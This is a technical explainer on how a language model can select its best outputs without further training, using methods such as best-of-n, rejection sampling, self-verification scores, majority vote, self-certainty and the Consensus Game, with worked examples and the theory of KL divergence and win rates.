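# Using a language model's own judgement to select its best outputs without further training

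## What it means for a model to select among its own answers

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, can answer one prompt several times, judge its own answers, and return the one it rates highest. Suppose the prompt asks for 47 × 38, and the model writes four solutions, which end in 1,686, 1,786, 1,776 and 1,886. The model is then given one solution at a time and asked whether it is correct. Say it gives "yes" a probability of 35% for 1,686, 80% for 1,786, 30% for 1,776 and 55% for 1,886. Ordinary code picks 1,786, which is right, and the user sees only that. This process doesn't change the model, so each new problem again takes four solutions and four judgements instead of one solution.

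Researchers usually call this procedure best-of-n, with n = 4 in the example. In rejection sampling, a closely related procedure, the program draws answers until one passes a test, such as a "yes" probability above 70%. Researchers use the term "rejection sampling" loosely. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) uses it for best-of-8, while *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses it for filtering answers by a threshold and then training the model on those that pass.

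### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, the program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the step repeats with the longer text. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities along the way:

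p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

A language model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to a prompt, and each run draws one sample from it. If solutions whose final answer is 1,786 have 40% of the probability, about two in five runs will give that answer.

A setting called temperature controls how much the samples vary. The program divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A token three times as likely as its rival at temperature 1 becomes nine times as likely at 0.5, and only about 1.7 times as likely at 2. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) includes samples from a model trained on news text at several temperatures. At temperature 2 the samples were ungrammatical. At 1 they were grammatical but often incoherent, and at 0.7 they read well and still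 varied. At 0 the model wrote the same sentence about a company's share price every time. Selection is pointless at temperature 0 because all the samples are identical.

The model is the generator when it writes candidate answers. The discriminator is whatever judges those answers, and here it is usually the same model, with the same weights (the numbers fixed by training) but a different prompt. Self-verification means that a model judges whether its own answers are correct. The "yes" probability in the example is one of several ways to turn such a judgement into a score.

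Any such score is a stand-in for what the user wants. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods that use extra computation when a model is in use, describes a chain of stand-ins. The user has a standard of acceptability that nobody can measure directly, a reward function approximates that standard, and a learned scoring function approximates the reward function. The score used for selection is the proxy reward, and the quality the user wants is the true reward. Overoptimisation means optimising the proxy so strongly that the true reward falls. Scores often come from a reward model, which developers train to give any answer a number, usually using people's choices between pairs of answers.

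Fine-tuning, the main alternative to selection, changes the model's weights through further training. The model trains either on examples or by reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores on its own attempts. Distillation here means fine-tuning a model so that a single sample resembles what best-of-n would have returned.

Selection changes the distribution of answers that users receive without changing the model's weights. KL divergence measures the size of this change. For each returned answer, we divide its probability under selection by its probability under the plain generator and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the returned answers, measured in nats, and is zero when selection changes nothing. For example, a procedure that drew only from the better half of the generator's distribution would double the probability of every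 answer in that half, so its divergence would be ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

### Why judging can be easier than writing

Saunders and colleagues ask why a model that can spot a mistake would make it in the first place, and answer that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them. Part of the reason may be that a generator commits to one token after another, so an early slip affects everything that follows, whereas a judge is given the finished answer and only has to output "yes" or "no". *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) considers this a plausible source of the difference. Some tasks also allow shortcuts for checking. Both 47 and 38 leave a remainder of 2 when divided by nine, so their product must leave 4, and of the four candidates above only 1,786 does. A wrong answer such as 1,795 would also pass, but the test takes less work than the multiplication and would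 be enough to choose among these four.

Computer science has a more precise version of the idea that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. In the satisfiability problem, the task is to assign true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that every clause is true. Nine variables allow 512 combinations, and each additional variable doubles that number. The running time of every known method also grows exponentially in the worst case, but checking a proposed assignment takes only one pass through the clauses. Problems whose solutions can be checked quickly form the class NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* uses Sudoku and crosswords as everyday examples of problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find.

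A single language model can, at least in principle, recognise correct answers that it can't readily produce. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a reward model whose score comes from a language model's own probabilities can score correct answers above wrong ones and still be unable to produce a correct one in a reasonable number of tries. Its example is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to its start. The judge in that example is a model trained in verification, rather than a generator that has only been given a new prompt.

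Whether checking an answer is easier than producing it depends on the task, and Saunders and colleagues illustrate this with two examples. A hash function scrambles any text into a short string of fixed length. Checking a claimed hash of a text requires computing the hash again, so it takes as much work as producing the answer. Inverting a hash means finding a text that produces a given string. For a well-designed function, this essentially requires guessing, but checking each guess takes only one computation.

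*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains when writing an answer can be easier than judging one. If a question has exactly one correct answer, anyone who can produce it can check other answers against it, so checking is rarely harder. As the number of correct answers grows, writing gets easier because any of them will do, but the judge may have to rule on borderline cases. For example, multiplying two large primes is quick, but there is no known quick way to decide whether an arbitrary large number is the product of exactly two primes. This exception matters less for best-of-n, because the judge only has to rank a handful of answers from one generator and can pass over any that are unclear. It matters more for open questions. Judging a plan to deal with climate change, an example from Saunders and colleagues, can raise economic questions that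 are as hard to evaluate as the plan.

Even when a task is favourable, a given model may be unable to exploit it. Song and colleagues gave 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles to models of the Qwen-2 family and had each model judge its own solutions. The models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained essentially nothing. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 9% of the puzzles in a single attempt, and about 26% of the solutions it kept after judging them were right. The researchers suspect that the smaller models lacked the reasoning needed to check a grid, even when told explicitly how to do it. On difficult mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models judge the individual steps of their own solutions and compared their judgements with those of human annotators. All three judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is encouraging, but a model could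 get the same result by rejecting every step on a problem where most steps are wrong.

Evidence is mixed on whether a model's own judgement helps it select correct answers to plain factual questions. Song and colleagues expected no gain, reasoning that a model either met the fact in training or did not. On a set of 3,610 trivia questions, self-filtering improved accuracy by less than one percentage point at every model size. Davidson and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts and found that the models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it. For a while, recognition was well above chance while recall was near zero. I think the two results are compatible, because Davidson and colleagues mostly tested candidates supplied from outside. A model that recognises the right answer but almost never writes it will rarely have a correct answer of its own to select.

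### Conditions for a gain

Song and colleagues describe selection as reweighting. The judge's score for each answer becomes a weight, and the answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times that weight. The generation-verification gap is the expected quality after reweighting minus the expected quality before. Suppose a generator is right 40% of the time, and the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 32 right and 18 wrong, so 64% of the accepted answers are right and the gap is 24 points. The judge helps despite its many mistakes because it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If the two rates were equal, the gap would be zero.

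For there to be any gain, three things have to hold:

- The samples must differ in quality.
- Some of them must be good.
- The judgement must track quality among answers to the same prompt.

Coverage is how much probability the generator gives to good answers, and it limits how often any judge can select one. With a 40% chance of success per sample, four independent samples contain at least one right answer 87% of the time. With a 5% chance per sample, that falls to 19%, so even a perfect judge would select a right answer only 19% of the time.

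A judge can look accurate and still be useless for choosing among answers to the same question. Consider a generator that gets an easy question right 90% of the time and a hard one right 20% of the time. A judge that scores every answer to the easy question 0.9 and every answer to the hard one 0.2 is perfectly calibrated, and its scores correlate with correctness across the two questions, but it cannot choose between two answers to either one. Saunders and colleagues measure a discriminator by how much best-of-n against it improves on a single sample, a quantity known as the generator-discriminator gap. They chose this measure partly to avoid confusing the ability to judge answers with the ability to judge how hard questions are.

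### Whose judgement it is

Papers on selection often group together results from quite different kinds of judges. The simplest judge is the generator itself, given a new prompt but no training in judging. Song and colleagues used this approach with base models, which have had only their initial training on large amounts of text, and included a few worked examples in the prompt. Commercial assistants fit this description less clearly, because their developers have usually fine-tuned them on human preferences, which may also teach them something about judging.

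Other models have learned to judge as well as write. Saunders and colleagues used human demonstrations and labels to fine-tune one model jointly to write summaries, say whether a summary contains flaws, and describe those flaws. They expected that any mistake the model "knows about" when writing would then also be available to it when critiquing. Training a model only to write may not have that effect. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to produce better solutions did not correspondingly improve its ability to judge them, whereas training it only to judge its own solutions also improved the solutions.

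The remaining option is a separate judge, either a reward model or a stronger language model. Reward models need expensive human labels, as Song and colleagues point out, and developers of the most capable model have no stronger one to use. These limits are much of the appeal of a model's own judgement. Song and colleagues also found that, for a fixed generator, the gain from selection rises with the judge's capability, so a result from a stronger judge can overstate what the generator would achieve by judging its own answers.

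"Without further training" means that no weights change during selection. The judge may have had extensive training beforehand, and in much of the research it has.

Earlier attempts to filter text with a separately trained discriminator brought little benefit. Caccia and colleagues tried rejection sampling with a discriminator's score and reported no additional insights. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained discriminators to tell human text from a model's text and used them to rank 100 samples per prompt. This did worse than ranking by the language model's own probabilities, but combining the two did help.

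## How a model's judgement is turned into a choice

To select an answer, a program needs a score for each candidate and a rule that turns the scores into a decision. The score and the rule are largely independent. For example, a program can use the same "yes" probability to accept candidates above a threshold, to rank them, or to weight a random draw.

### Rules for choosing

Accept-or-resample needs only a yes or no from the judge:

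1. Draw an answer from the generator.
2. Ask the judge whether the answer is acceptable.
3. If the verdict is yes, return the answer. If it is no, go back to step 1.
4. After m failed attempts, return the best-scoring answer so far, or none.

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines rejection sampling as this procedure without the fourth step. If the judge accepts a share a of the generator's answers, the uncapped procedure takes 1/a attempts on average, and the first m attempts all fail with probability (1 − a)^m. For example, if the judge accepts half of all answers, the uncapped procedure takes two attempts on average, and with a cap of four, every attempt fails one time in sixteen. The cap matters because the judge may reject everything the generator writes on some prompts.

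Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring of n answers, and the compute it needs is known in advance. It can also generate the n answers in parallel, whereas accept-or-resample must judge each answer before generating another.

Exact rejection sampling gives finer control over how much the score counts. It draws answers from what researchers call a reward-tilted distribution:

p_β(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

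Here r is the score, and a larger β makes the score count for less. Of all distributions over answers, this one has the highest average score after a deduction of β times its KL divergence from the generator. To sample from it, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, draw an answer from the generator and accept it with probability

exp((r(x, y) − r_max) / β),

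where r_max is the highest score available. An answer with the highest score always passes, and lower-scoring answers pass less often. The chance of drawing and then accepting a given answer is p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) times a constant, as the tilted distribution requires.

Suppose half of a generator's answers score 1 and the other half score 0. With β = 0.5, the program accepts every answer that scores 1 and 13.5% of those that score 0, so 88% of returned answers score 1. With β = 0.1, it accepts fewer than one in 20,000 of the answers that score 0. As β approaches zero, the program accepts only top-scoring answers, and Liu and colleagues treat best-of-n as this special case of their method. As β grows, the program accepts nearly every answer, so users get roughly what the generator would produce without selection.

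The difficulty is that r_max is rarely known. Any higher number also gives the right distribution, but overestimating the maximum by δ multiplies the average number of draws by exp(δ/β). For example, a "yes" probability cannot exceed 1, so 1 is a safe bound. But if the best answer to a hard question scores only 0.5, using that bound with β = 0.1 multiplies the average number of draws by 148. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that rejection sampling is computationally infeasible when the distribution is tilted strongly toward high scores, and *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) identifies low acceptance rates as the method's main problem. Liu and colleagues avoided the bound by estimating acceptance probabilities from 64 sampled answers. This makes the method approximate, because a better answer may lie outside the batch. Their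 judge was a separate reward model with 11 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, and they used the selected answers to train a smaller model.

An approximation that takes less computation is to draw a fixed number k of answers and pick one at random, with chances proportional to exp(r/β). Li, Jelassi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Q-Probe* that the distribution of the chosen answer approaches the tilted distribution as k grows. They scored each answer with a small linear function of the generator's internal representation of it. They had to train this function for each task, though training took only seconds. Another variant, Best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of samples instead of a fixed n. According to *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), it comes close to the tilted distribution if the scores are uniformly distributed.

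### Scores from an explicit judgement

The cheapest explicit score is the "yes" probability. After asking the model whether an answer is correct, the program computes

score = Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No])

from the probabilities of the next token. The division is necessary because some probability goes to other tokens. If "Yes" has 56%, "No" has 14% and the remaining 30% is spread over words such as "The", the score is 0.80. Best-of-n uses only the order of these scores, so it doesn't require that answers with a score of 0.80 be right 80% of the time.

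A different format shows all the candidates together. Welleck and colleagues give the example of a program that collects several proofs in one prompt and asks the model which is best. If the candidates carry letters, the program can read the probability of each letter. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, describe three problems with this format:

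- The probabilities change with the order of the options. The researchers shuffled the options and averaged the results.
- Two correct candidates split the probability between them, which makes scores hard to compare across questions.
- If every candidate is wrong, the model still has to choose one. Adding "none of the above" gives it a way to express doubt.

Ren and colleagues compared the formats on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Google's PaLM-2 Large wrote four answers to each question and judged them without any training for the task, and a separate fine-tuned model graded the chosen answers for truthfulness. Selecting by "yes" probability gave a truthful answer 59.1% of the time, and the lettered format did so 58.3% of the time. Choosing the answer that the generator had assigned the highest probability gave only 48.2%, partly because this measure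 favours short answers. Dividing by length raised that to 52.8%. When OpenAI's GPT-3 judged its own answers, the lettered format did better, at 72.2% against 67.8% for the "yes" probability. The researchers also combined the two, using letters to choose an answer and its "yes" probability to decide whether to give it to the user.

Both scores require access to output probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. They also don't let the model work through a solution before judging it. The alternative is to have the model write out its checks and end with a verdict or a mark from 1 to 10. Single marks are coarse and often tie, so the program can repeat the review at a nonzero temperature and average the results. For example, marks of 7, 9, 8, 8 and 9 average 8.2. Averaging reduces the random variation between reviews, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes in every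 review. It also takes more computation, since the model must write n × k reviews to review n answers k times each.

A model's reasoning can influence its verdict only if the reasoning comes first. In *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) had the model name the better of two answers with a single token, after which it may explain why. Explanations written after the choice can help during training, but they cannot change that choice.

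Lee and colleagues used these pairwise verdicts in a knockout tournament. The program pairs off the candidates, keeps each winner, and repeats until one is left. Each comparison removes one candidate, so n candidates need n − 1 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take n(n − 1)/2. For 16 candidates, that is 15 instead of 120. The judge may favour whichever answer it sees first, so they presented each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities, which doubles the number of judging calls.

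The same model wrote and judged the answers, but the researchers had fine-tuned it for both jobs, starting from Meta's Llama-2-7B and using human preferences between pairs of replies. On unseen pairs from one dataset, the model agreed with the human choice 68% of the time, slightly more often than a conventional reward model. Errors at that rate matter in a knockout tournament, because one loss eliminates a candidate. If the best of 16 answers has an 80% chance of winning each match, it wins all four rounds only 41% of the time.

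### Choosing without asking for a verdict

Some methods select an answer without ever asking whether it is good. The best known is majority vote, or self-consistency. The model writes several solutions, the program extracts the final answer from each, and the most frequent one wins:

ŷ = the value of y that maximises the number of samples i with yᵢ = y

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) tested this with 40 solutions per problem. Voting improved accuracy on arithmetic over a single chain of reasoning for all four language models in the study. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that PaLM-540B, an older Google model, scored 56.5% on GSM8K school maths problems with one chain and 74.4% with 40 votes.

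A vote can succeed even when most samples are wrong. If a model reaches the right answer 30% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over seven wrong ones, 40 samples will contain about 12 votes for the right answer and four for each wrong one. But if a single wrong answer makes up 40% of the samples, drawing more samples makes that answer more likely to win. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes the vote as an estimate of the model's distribution over final answers. More samples make the estimate more precise but don't change which answer is most probable.

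Voting also requires answers that a program can match. Two essays or two computer programs are almost never identical, so every candidate gets one vote. Universal self-consistency instead puts all the candidates in one prompt and asks the model that generated them to pick the most consistent one. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 87.3% on GSM8K with this method when it chose among eight candidates, but 85.7% among 64. Majority vote rose from 89.4% to 91.0% with the same increase in candidates.

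The prompt works much better for some models than for others. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested it with eight candidates on five sets of contest mathematics. With Qwen3-14B, average accuracy was 65.1%, compared with 62.4% for majority vote. With gpt-oss-20b, the two methods were level. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the prompt reached 13.6%, well below the 25.1% the model got from a single attempt.

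Kang and colleagues proposed a score called self-certainty, which uses the probabilities that a model computes while writing. For an answer of T tokens and a vocabulary of V possible tokens,

self-certainty = −(1 / (T·V)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V · p(j | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)),

where i runs over positions in the answer and j over the whole vocabulary. At each position the formula measures the KL divergence from a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely, to the model's distribution, and it then averages over positions. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 25% each give 0. Probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.43, and 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 2.08. The token that the model actually wrote has no special weight. The score depends on how firmly the model ruled out the alternatives.

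Kang and colleagues tested self-certainty mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without training a judge. They discarded solutions if a program could not extract a final answer from them, so the fairest baseline is the first usable solution. On the MATH set of competition problems, that baseline was right 49.1% of the time. Choosing the most self-certain of 64 solutions raised accuracy to 56.7%, but majority vote reached 63.4%. On a second mathematics set, self-certainty kept improving up to 64 samples, while other measures of confidence levelled off or fell after 16. Those other measures also tended to favour longer answers.

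The researchers then combined the two signals. They ranked N solutions by self-certainty and gave the solution at rank r (N − r + 1)^p votes for its final answer. With p = 0 this is an ordinary majority vote, and with a very large p the top-ranked solution always wins. On MATH with 64 samples, p = 1.2 gave 64.1%, only 0.7 points above the majority vote, and p = 2 gave 60.0%. The best p changed with the number of samples, so a user would have to tune p on problems with known answers to be sure of even this small gain.

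Self-certainty is more useful where voting is impossible. On a set of programming tasks, it beat greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, with both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the larger Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Asking the model to pick the most consistent program did worse than greedy decoding with Llama. But self-certainty requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, so it only works with models whose full output distribution the user can read.

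### Four candidates and several winners

An invented example shows how much the rule can matter. The question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and six numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. A model writes four solutions and then gives each a "yes" probability:

| Solution | Final answer | Mistake | "Yes" probability |
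|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53 | Counts the six shared multiples twice | 0.60 |
| B | 53 | Counts the six shared multiples twice | 0.55 |
| C | 47 | None | 0.70 |
| D | 41 | Subtracts the six shared multiples twice | 0.85 |

Best-of-4 returns D, because it has the highest "yes" probability. Majority vote returns 53, which has two votes. The tournament pairs A with B and C with D. If the judge prefers A and C in those pairs, and then prefers C to A, the tournament returns C's answer, 47. Accept-or-resample with a pass mark of 0.65 rejects A and B and then accepts C, so it also returns 47 and never draws D.

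| Rule | Calls to write | Calls to judge | Total | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 by "yes" probability | 4 | 4 | 8 | 41 |
| Majority vote | 4 | 0 | 4 | 53 |
| Knockout, each pair in one order | 4 | 3 | 7 | 47 |
| Accept-or-resample, pass mark 0.65 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 47 |

The two successful rules relied partly on luck. Accept-or-resample would have returned 41 if the model had written D first. The tournament's result depends on the pairings, because pairwise judgements can be inconsistent. Suppose the judge would also have preferred B to C, D to A and D to B. Then 41 would have won if the first round had paired A with D and B with C.

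Presenting each pair in both orders would raise the tournament's total to 10 calls. Five written reviews per solution would take 24 calls in total, and a single prompt asking for the most consistent solution would take five. Self-certainty needs only the four calls that write the solutions. Calls also differ in how much compute they use. Writing a solution or a review can take hundreds of tokens, while for a "yes" probability the model only has to read the text once and compute the probabilities for one more token.

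### Reconciling two rankings: the Consensus Game

A model can rank candidates by how likely it is to write each one or by how likely it is to label each one correct, and the two rankings often differ. Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *The Consensus Game*, treat the two methods as players in a game and look for a compromise between them.

In the game, a coin toss selects the word "correct" or "incorrect", and only the generator sees the result. The generator then chooses a candidate from a fixed list to match the word. The discriminator sees the candidate and guesses the word. Both players receive 1 point if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

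These payoffs reward agreement, whether or not the agreed answer is correct. The players would score perfectly if both treated "Nairobi" as the correct birthplace of Barack Obama and "Honolulu" as an incorrect one. Jacob and colleagues therefore penalise each player for moving away from its starting probabilities, which come from the language model under different prompts. The penalty is λ times the KL divergence from those probabilities.

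The program then plays the game repeatedly on paper. After t rounds, the generator's probability of choosing candidate y for the word v becomes

π(y | v) ∝ exp{ [Q(y | v) + λ · log π₁(y | v)] / [1/(ηt) + λ] },

where π₁ is the starting probability, Q is half the average probability so far that the discriminator matches y with v, and η sets the speed of adjustment. The discriminator follows a corresponding rule. As t grows, the term 1/(ηt) disappears and the formula approaches π₁ · exp(Q/λ), which is a reward-tilted distribution with the other player's agreement as the reward. Q can't exceed one half, so with the researchers' setting of λ = 0.1, agreement can change the odds between two candidates by a factor of at most e⁵, or about 148.

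No weights change, and the model is not run again after it produces the starting probabilities. The researchers ran 5,000 rounds at about 40 microseconds each, which took about 0.2 seconds in total.

The main result is on multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, LLaMA-7B scored 47.3% when ranking options as a generator and 42.7% as a discriminator. The game's final discriminator scored 58.3%, above the published 56.0% for LLaMA-65B, a model about nine times as large. Much of the gain came from a simpler step before the game began, which compared each option's probability under a prompt for a correct answer with its probability under a prompt for an incorrect one. That step alone raised accuracy to 56.5%.

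These tests supplied the options, so they give little evidence of how well a model selects among its own answers. Two other tests used sampled answers, and the gains were small. On GSM8K with 20 solutions per problem, LLaMA-13B scored 23.0% with the game's discriminator and 22.5% with majority vote, a difference of about one standard deviation. On TruthfulQA with ten answers per question, the game's final generator raised LLaMA-13B from 33.1% with greedy decoding to 39.8%, but the model's starting discriminator alone reached 39.1%.

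### Judging before the answer is finished

Rejecting a complete answer wastes all the work that went into it, including any good steps. Botta and colleagues show how large this waste can be with a generator that writes strings of D random zeros and ones, where only the string of all zeros is acceptable. Testing complete strings takes 2^D attempts on average, each D tokens long. With a perfect judge of unfinished strings, the program can reject each wrong digit at once and needs only about 2D tokens. For D = 10, this reduces the average from 10,240 tokens to about 20.

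Early rejection can also distort the distribution of answers. Suppose a three-digit binary string is acceptable if it contains at least one zero. Seven strings qualify, so each should appear one time in seven. A judge that checks only whether success is still possible accepts the prefix 11 and then forces a zero, so 110 appears one time in four. Accepting 11 half as often as 10 corrects this, because only half of its completions are acceptable. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) describes a general version of this method, which weights each step by a value function that estimates how good the answers continuing from that step will be.

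Two recent methods judge a language model's own answers early, but both train the judge. In RAIN, the model evaluates and rewinds its own partial text without further training.

In *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute*, Manvi, Singh and Ermon (2024) ask the model, "Would you do better if you started over?" The score is Pr[No] / (Pr[No] + Pr[Yes]), and the program can compute it at any point in an answer. To teach Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to answer the question, the researchers sampled pairs of its own replies and had an outside reward model compare them. The right response was "No" if a reply won or tied, because a fresh attempt was unlikely to be better, and "Yes" if it lost. They fine-tuned the model on about 30,000 such comparisons, including replies cut off at random points, so the model judges its own answers by standards it learned from the reward model.

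A system can use the score to rank finished answers, decide when to stop sampling, or abandon weak answers early. With 16 samples, the model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 84% to 91%, and its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, rose from 21% to 34%. Stopping once the model predicted no further improvement kept 74% of the gain with an average of 1.2 samples. In a separate test, abandoning three-quarters of the samples partway through reduced token use by 56% with very little loss of quality.

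Xiong and colleagues judge reasoning one step at a time. A gate scores each step, and the program keeps the step if its score reaches a threshold. Otherwise, the generator tries again from the same point. The gate is the generator's own network with a small set of extra trained weights, which the program switches on for judging and off for writing. To limit computation, the program keeps the best-scoring attempt after a fixed number of attempts at one position, and it accepts every later step after a fixed number of rejections in the whole solution.

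To label steps for training, the researchers had the generator complete each partial solution many times and counted how often it reached the right answer. They trained the gate to reject the first step at which this success rate had clearly fallen a set proportion below its value at the start of the problem, and to accept the steps before it. They left later steps unlabelled, since the earlier mistake might explain their low success rate. They also trained the gate to rank alternative steps from the same point, so that it could not succeed merely by recognising hard problems. A last round of reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers.

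The table gives average accuracy on the five sets of contest mathematics and, in brackets, the number of generated tokens relative to a single attempt.

| Generator | Single attempt | Step rejection | Majority vote of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5% | 64.6% (1.21×) | 62.4% (8.11×) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.1% | 30.5% (1.40×) | 30.2% (8.06×) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7% | 66.8% (1.28×) | 70.6% (7.34×) |

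Step rejection roughly matched or beat the vote for two of the three generators and produced far less text, although the token counts exclude the computation used to read and judge each step. As a control, Xiong and colleagues rejected steps at random. This left Qwen3-14B's accuracy unchanged and lowered the DeepSeek model's, so for those two the gain depended on which steps the gate rejected. For gpt-oss-20b, random rejection raised accuracy to 60.3%, which suggests that some of its improvement came from resampling alone.

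## Theory: selection with an accurate score

This section assumes that a judge's score exactly measures the quality the user wants, which gives an upper limit on what any judge could achieve. Real scores contain errors, which can reverse the gains from selection. Most papers on this theory discuss a separately trained reward model, but their mathematics applies to any method that gives each answer a number, including a generator that scores its own answers by its probability of saying "yes".

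### The rank of the selected answer

The calculations are easier with ranks than with scores. An answer's quantile u is the share of the generator's answers to the same prompt that score no higher than it does. If no two answers tie, a single sample's quantile is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, since a tenth of samples fall in the top tenth, a tenth in the next, and so on.

The best of n samples falls below a given u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the selected answer's quantile:

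n · u^(n−1)

A single sample has density 1 everywhere, so this expression is also the factor by which selection multiplies an answer's probability. With n = 4, the very best answers become four times as likely. The median answer becomes half as likely (4 × 0.5³), and an answer at u = 0.1 becomes 250 times less likely. The average quantile of the selected answer is n/(n + 1), or 0.8 for n = 4.

### How far the output distribution moves

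The KL divergence from the generator is the average logarithm of that factor over the returned answers. The logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) · ln u, and the average of ln u for the best of n samples is −1/n. Therefore

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This is 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The formula doesn't depend on the generator, the prompt or the judge. For large n the divergence is close to ln n − 1, so each doubling of the samples adds about 0.69 nats. A divergence of 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples, and 20 nats about 1.3 billion, so best-of-n can't move far from the generator with a practical number of samples.

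*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that this formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its simplest counterexample is a generator that produces a better and a worse answer with probability one half each. Best-of-n returns the worse answer only if all n samples are that answer, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. With n = 4, the true divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. As n grows, the true divergence levels off at ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because best-of-n returns the better answer almost every time. The formula's value keeps rising, and at n = 1,000 it is more than eight times the true divergence.

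The derivation fails here because it assumes that every sample is a different answer. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For 16 essays, each with a probability below one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. The error can be larger for short factual answers. Beirami and colleagues sampled answers to questions such as "What is the capital of France?" from Google's Gemma 9B, using the model's own probability for each answer as the score. The formula already overstated the divergence noticeably at around 20 samples.

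Coarse scores have a similar effect. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) gives a more general proof of the bound that also covers answers with equal scores. If a judge outputs only "yes" or "no", with "yes" for half of the generator's answers, and the program breaks ties at random, the divergence is the same as in the two-answer example, however long and varied the answers are. Mroueh also shows that the formula is exact when scores vary continuously and no two answers share one.

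The correction makes best-of-n look better. Published graphs often plot quality against the divergence given by the formula. If the true divergence is smaller, best-of-n achieved the same quality while staying closer to the generator than those graphs show.

### Win rates

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which the selected answer beats an opponent, with a draw counting as half a win. It depends only on the order of the scores. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) prefer it to average reward because people's choices between pairs of answers show which answer is better, but not by how much on any fixed scale.

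If the opponent is a fresh sample from the generator, the comparison involves n + 1 independent answers. Each is equally likely to be the best of them, so the fresh sample wins with probability 1/(n + 1) and the selected answer wins with probability

n/(n + 1)

Beirami and colleagues prove that this is also an upper bound, because the opponent's answer can sometimes equal the selected one. If the best possible answer makes up 40% of the generator's distribution, the win rate levels off at 80%. Best-of-n ends up returning that answer every time, but the opponent matches it in 40% of comparisons, and each tie counts as half a win.

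An evaluator can avoid generating an extra answer by picking the opponent at random from the n candidates. The opponent is then the selected answer itself with probability 1/n, which counts as a draw. In every other case the selected answer wins, so the win rate is

1 − 1/(2n)

For n = 2, the first formula gives 67% and the second gives 75%, so papers can report either number for best-of-2 with a perfect judge. Only the opponent differs, while the generator and the quality of the returned answers are the same. An evaluator who used the second method and discarded draws would get 100% for every n above 1.

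The table gives the value of each formula, along with the expected score of the selected answer when scores follow a normal distribution.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate against a fresh sample | Win rate against a random candidate | Expected score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 75.0% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 87.5% | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 96.9% | 1.77 |
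| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 99.2% | 2.34 |
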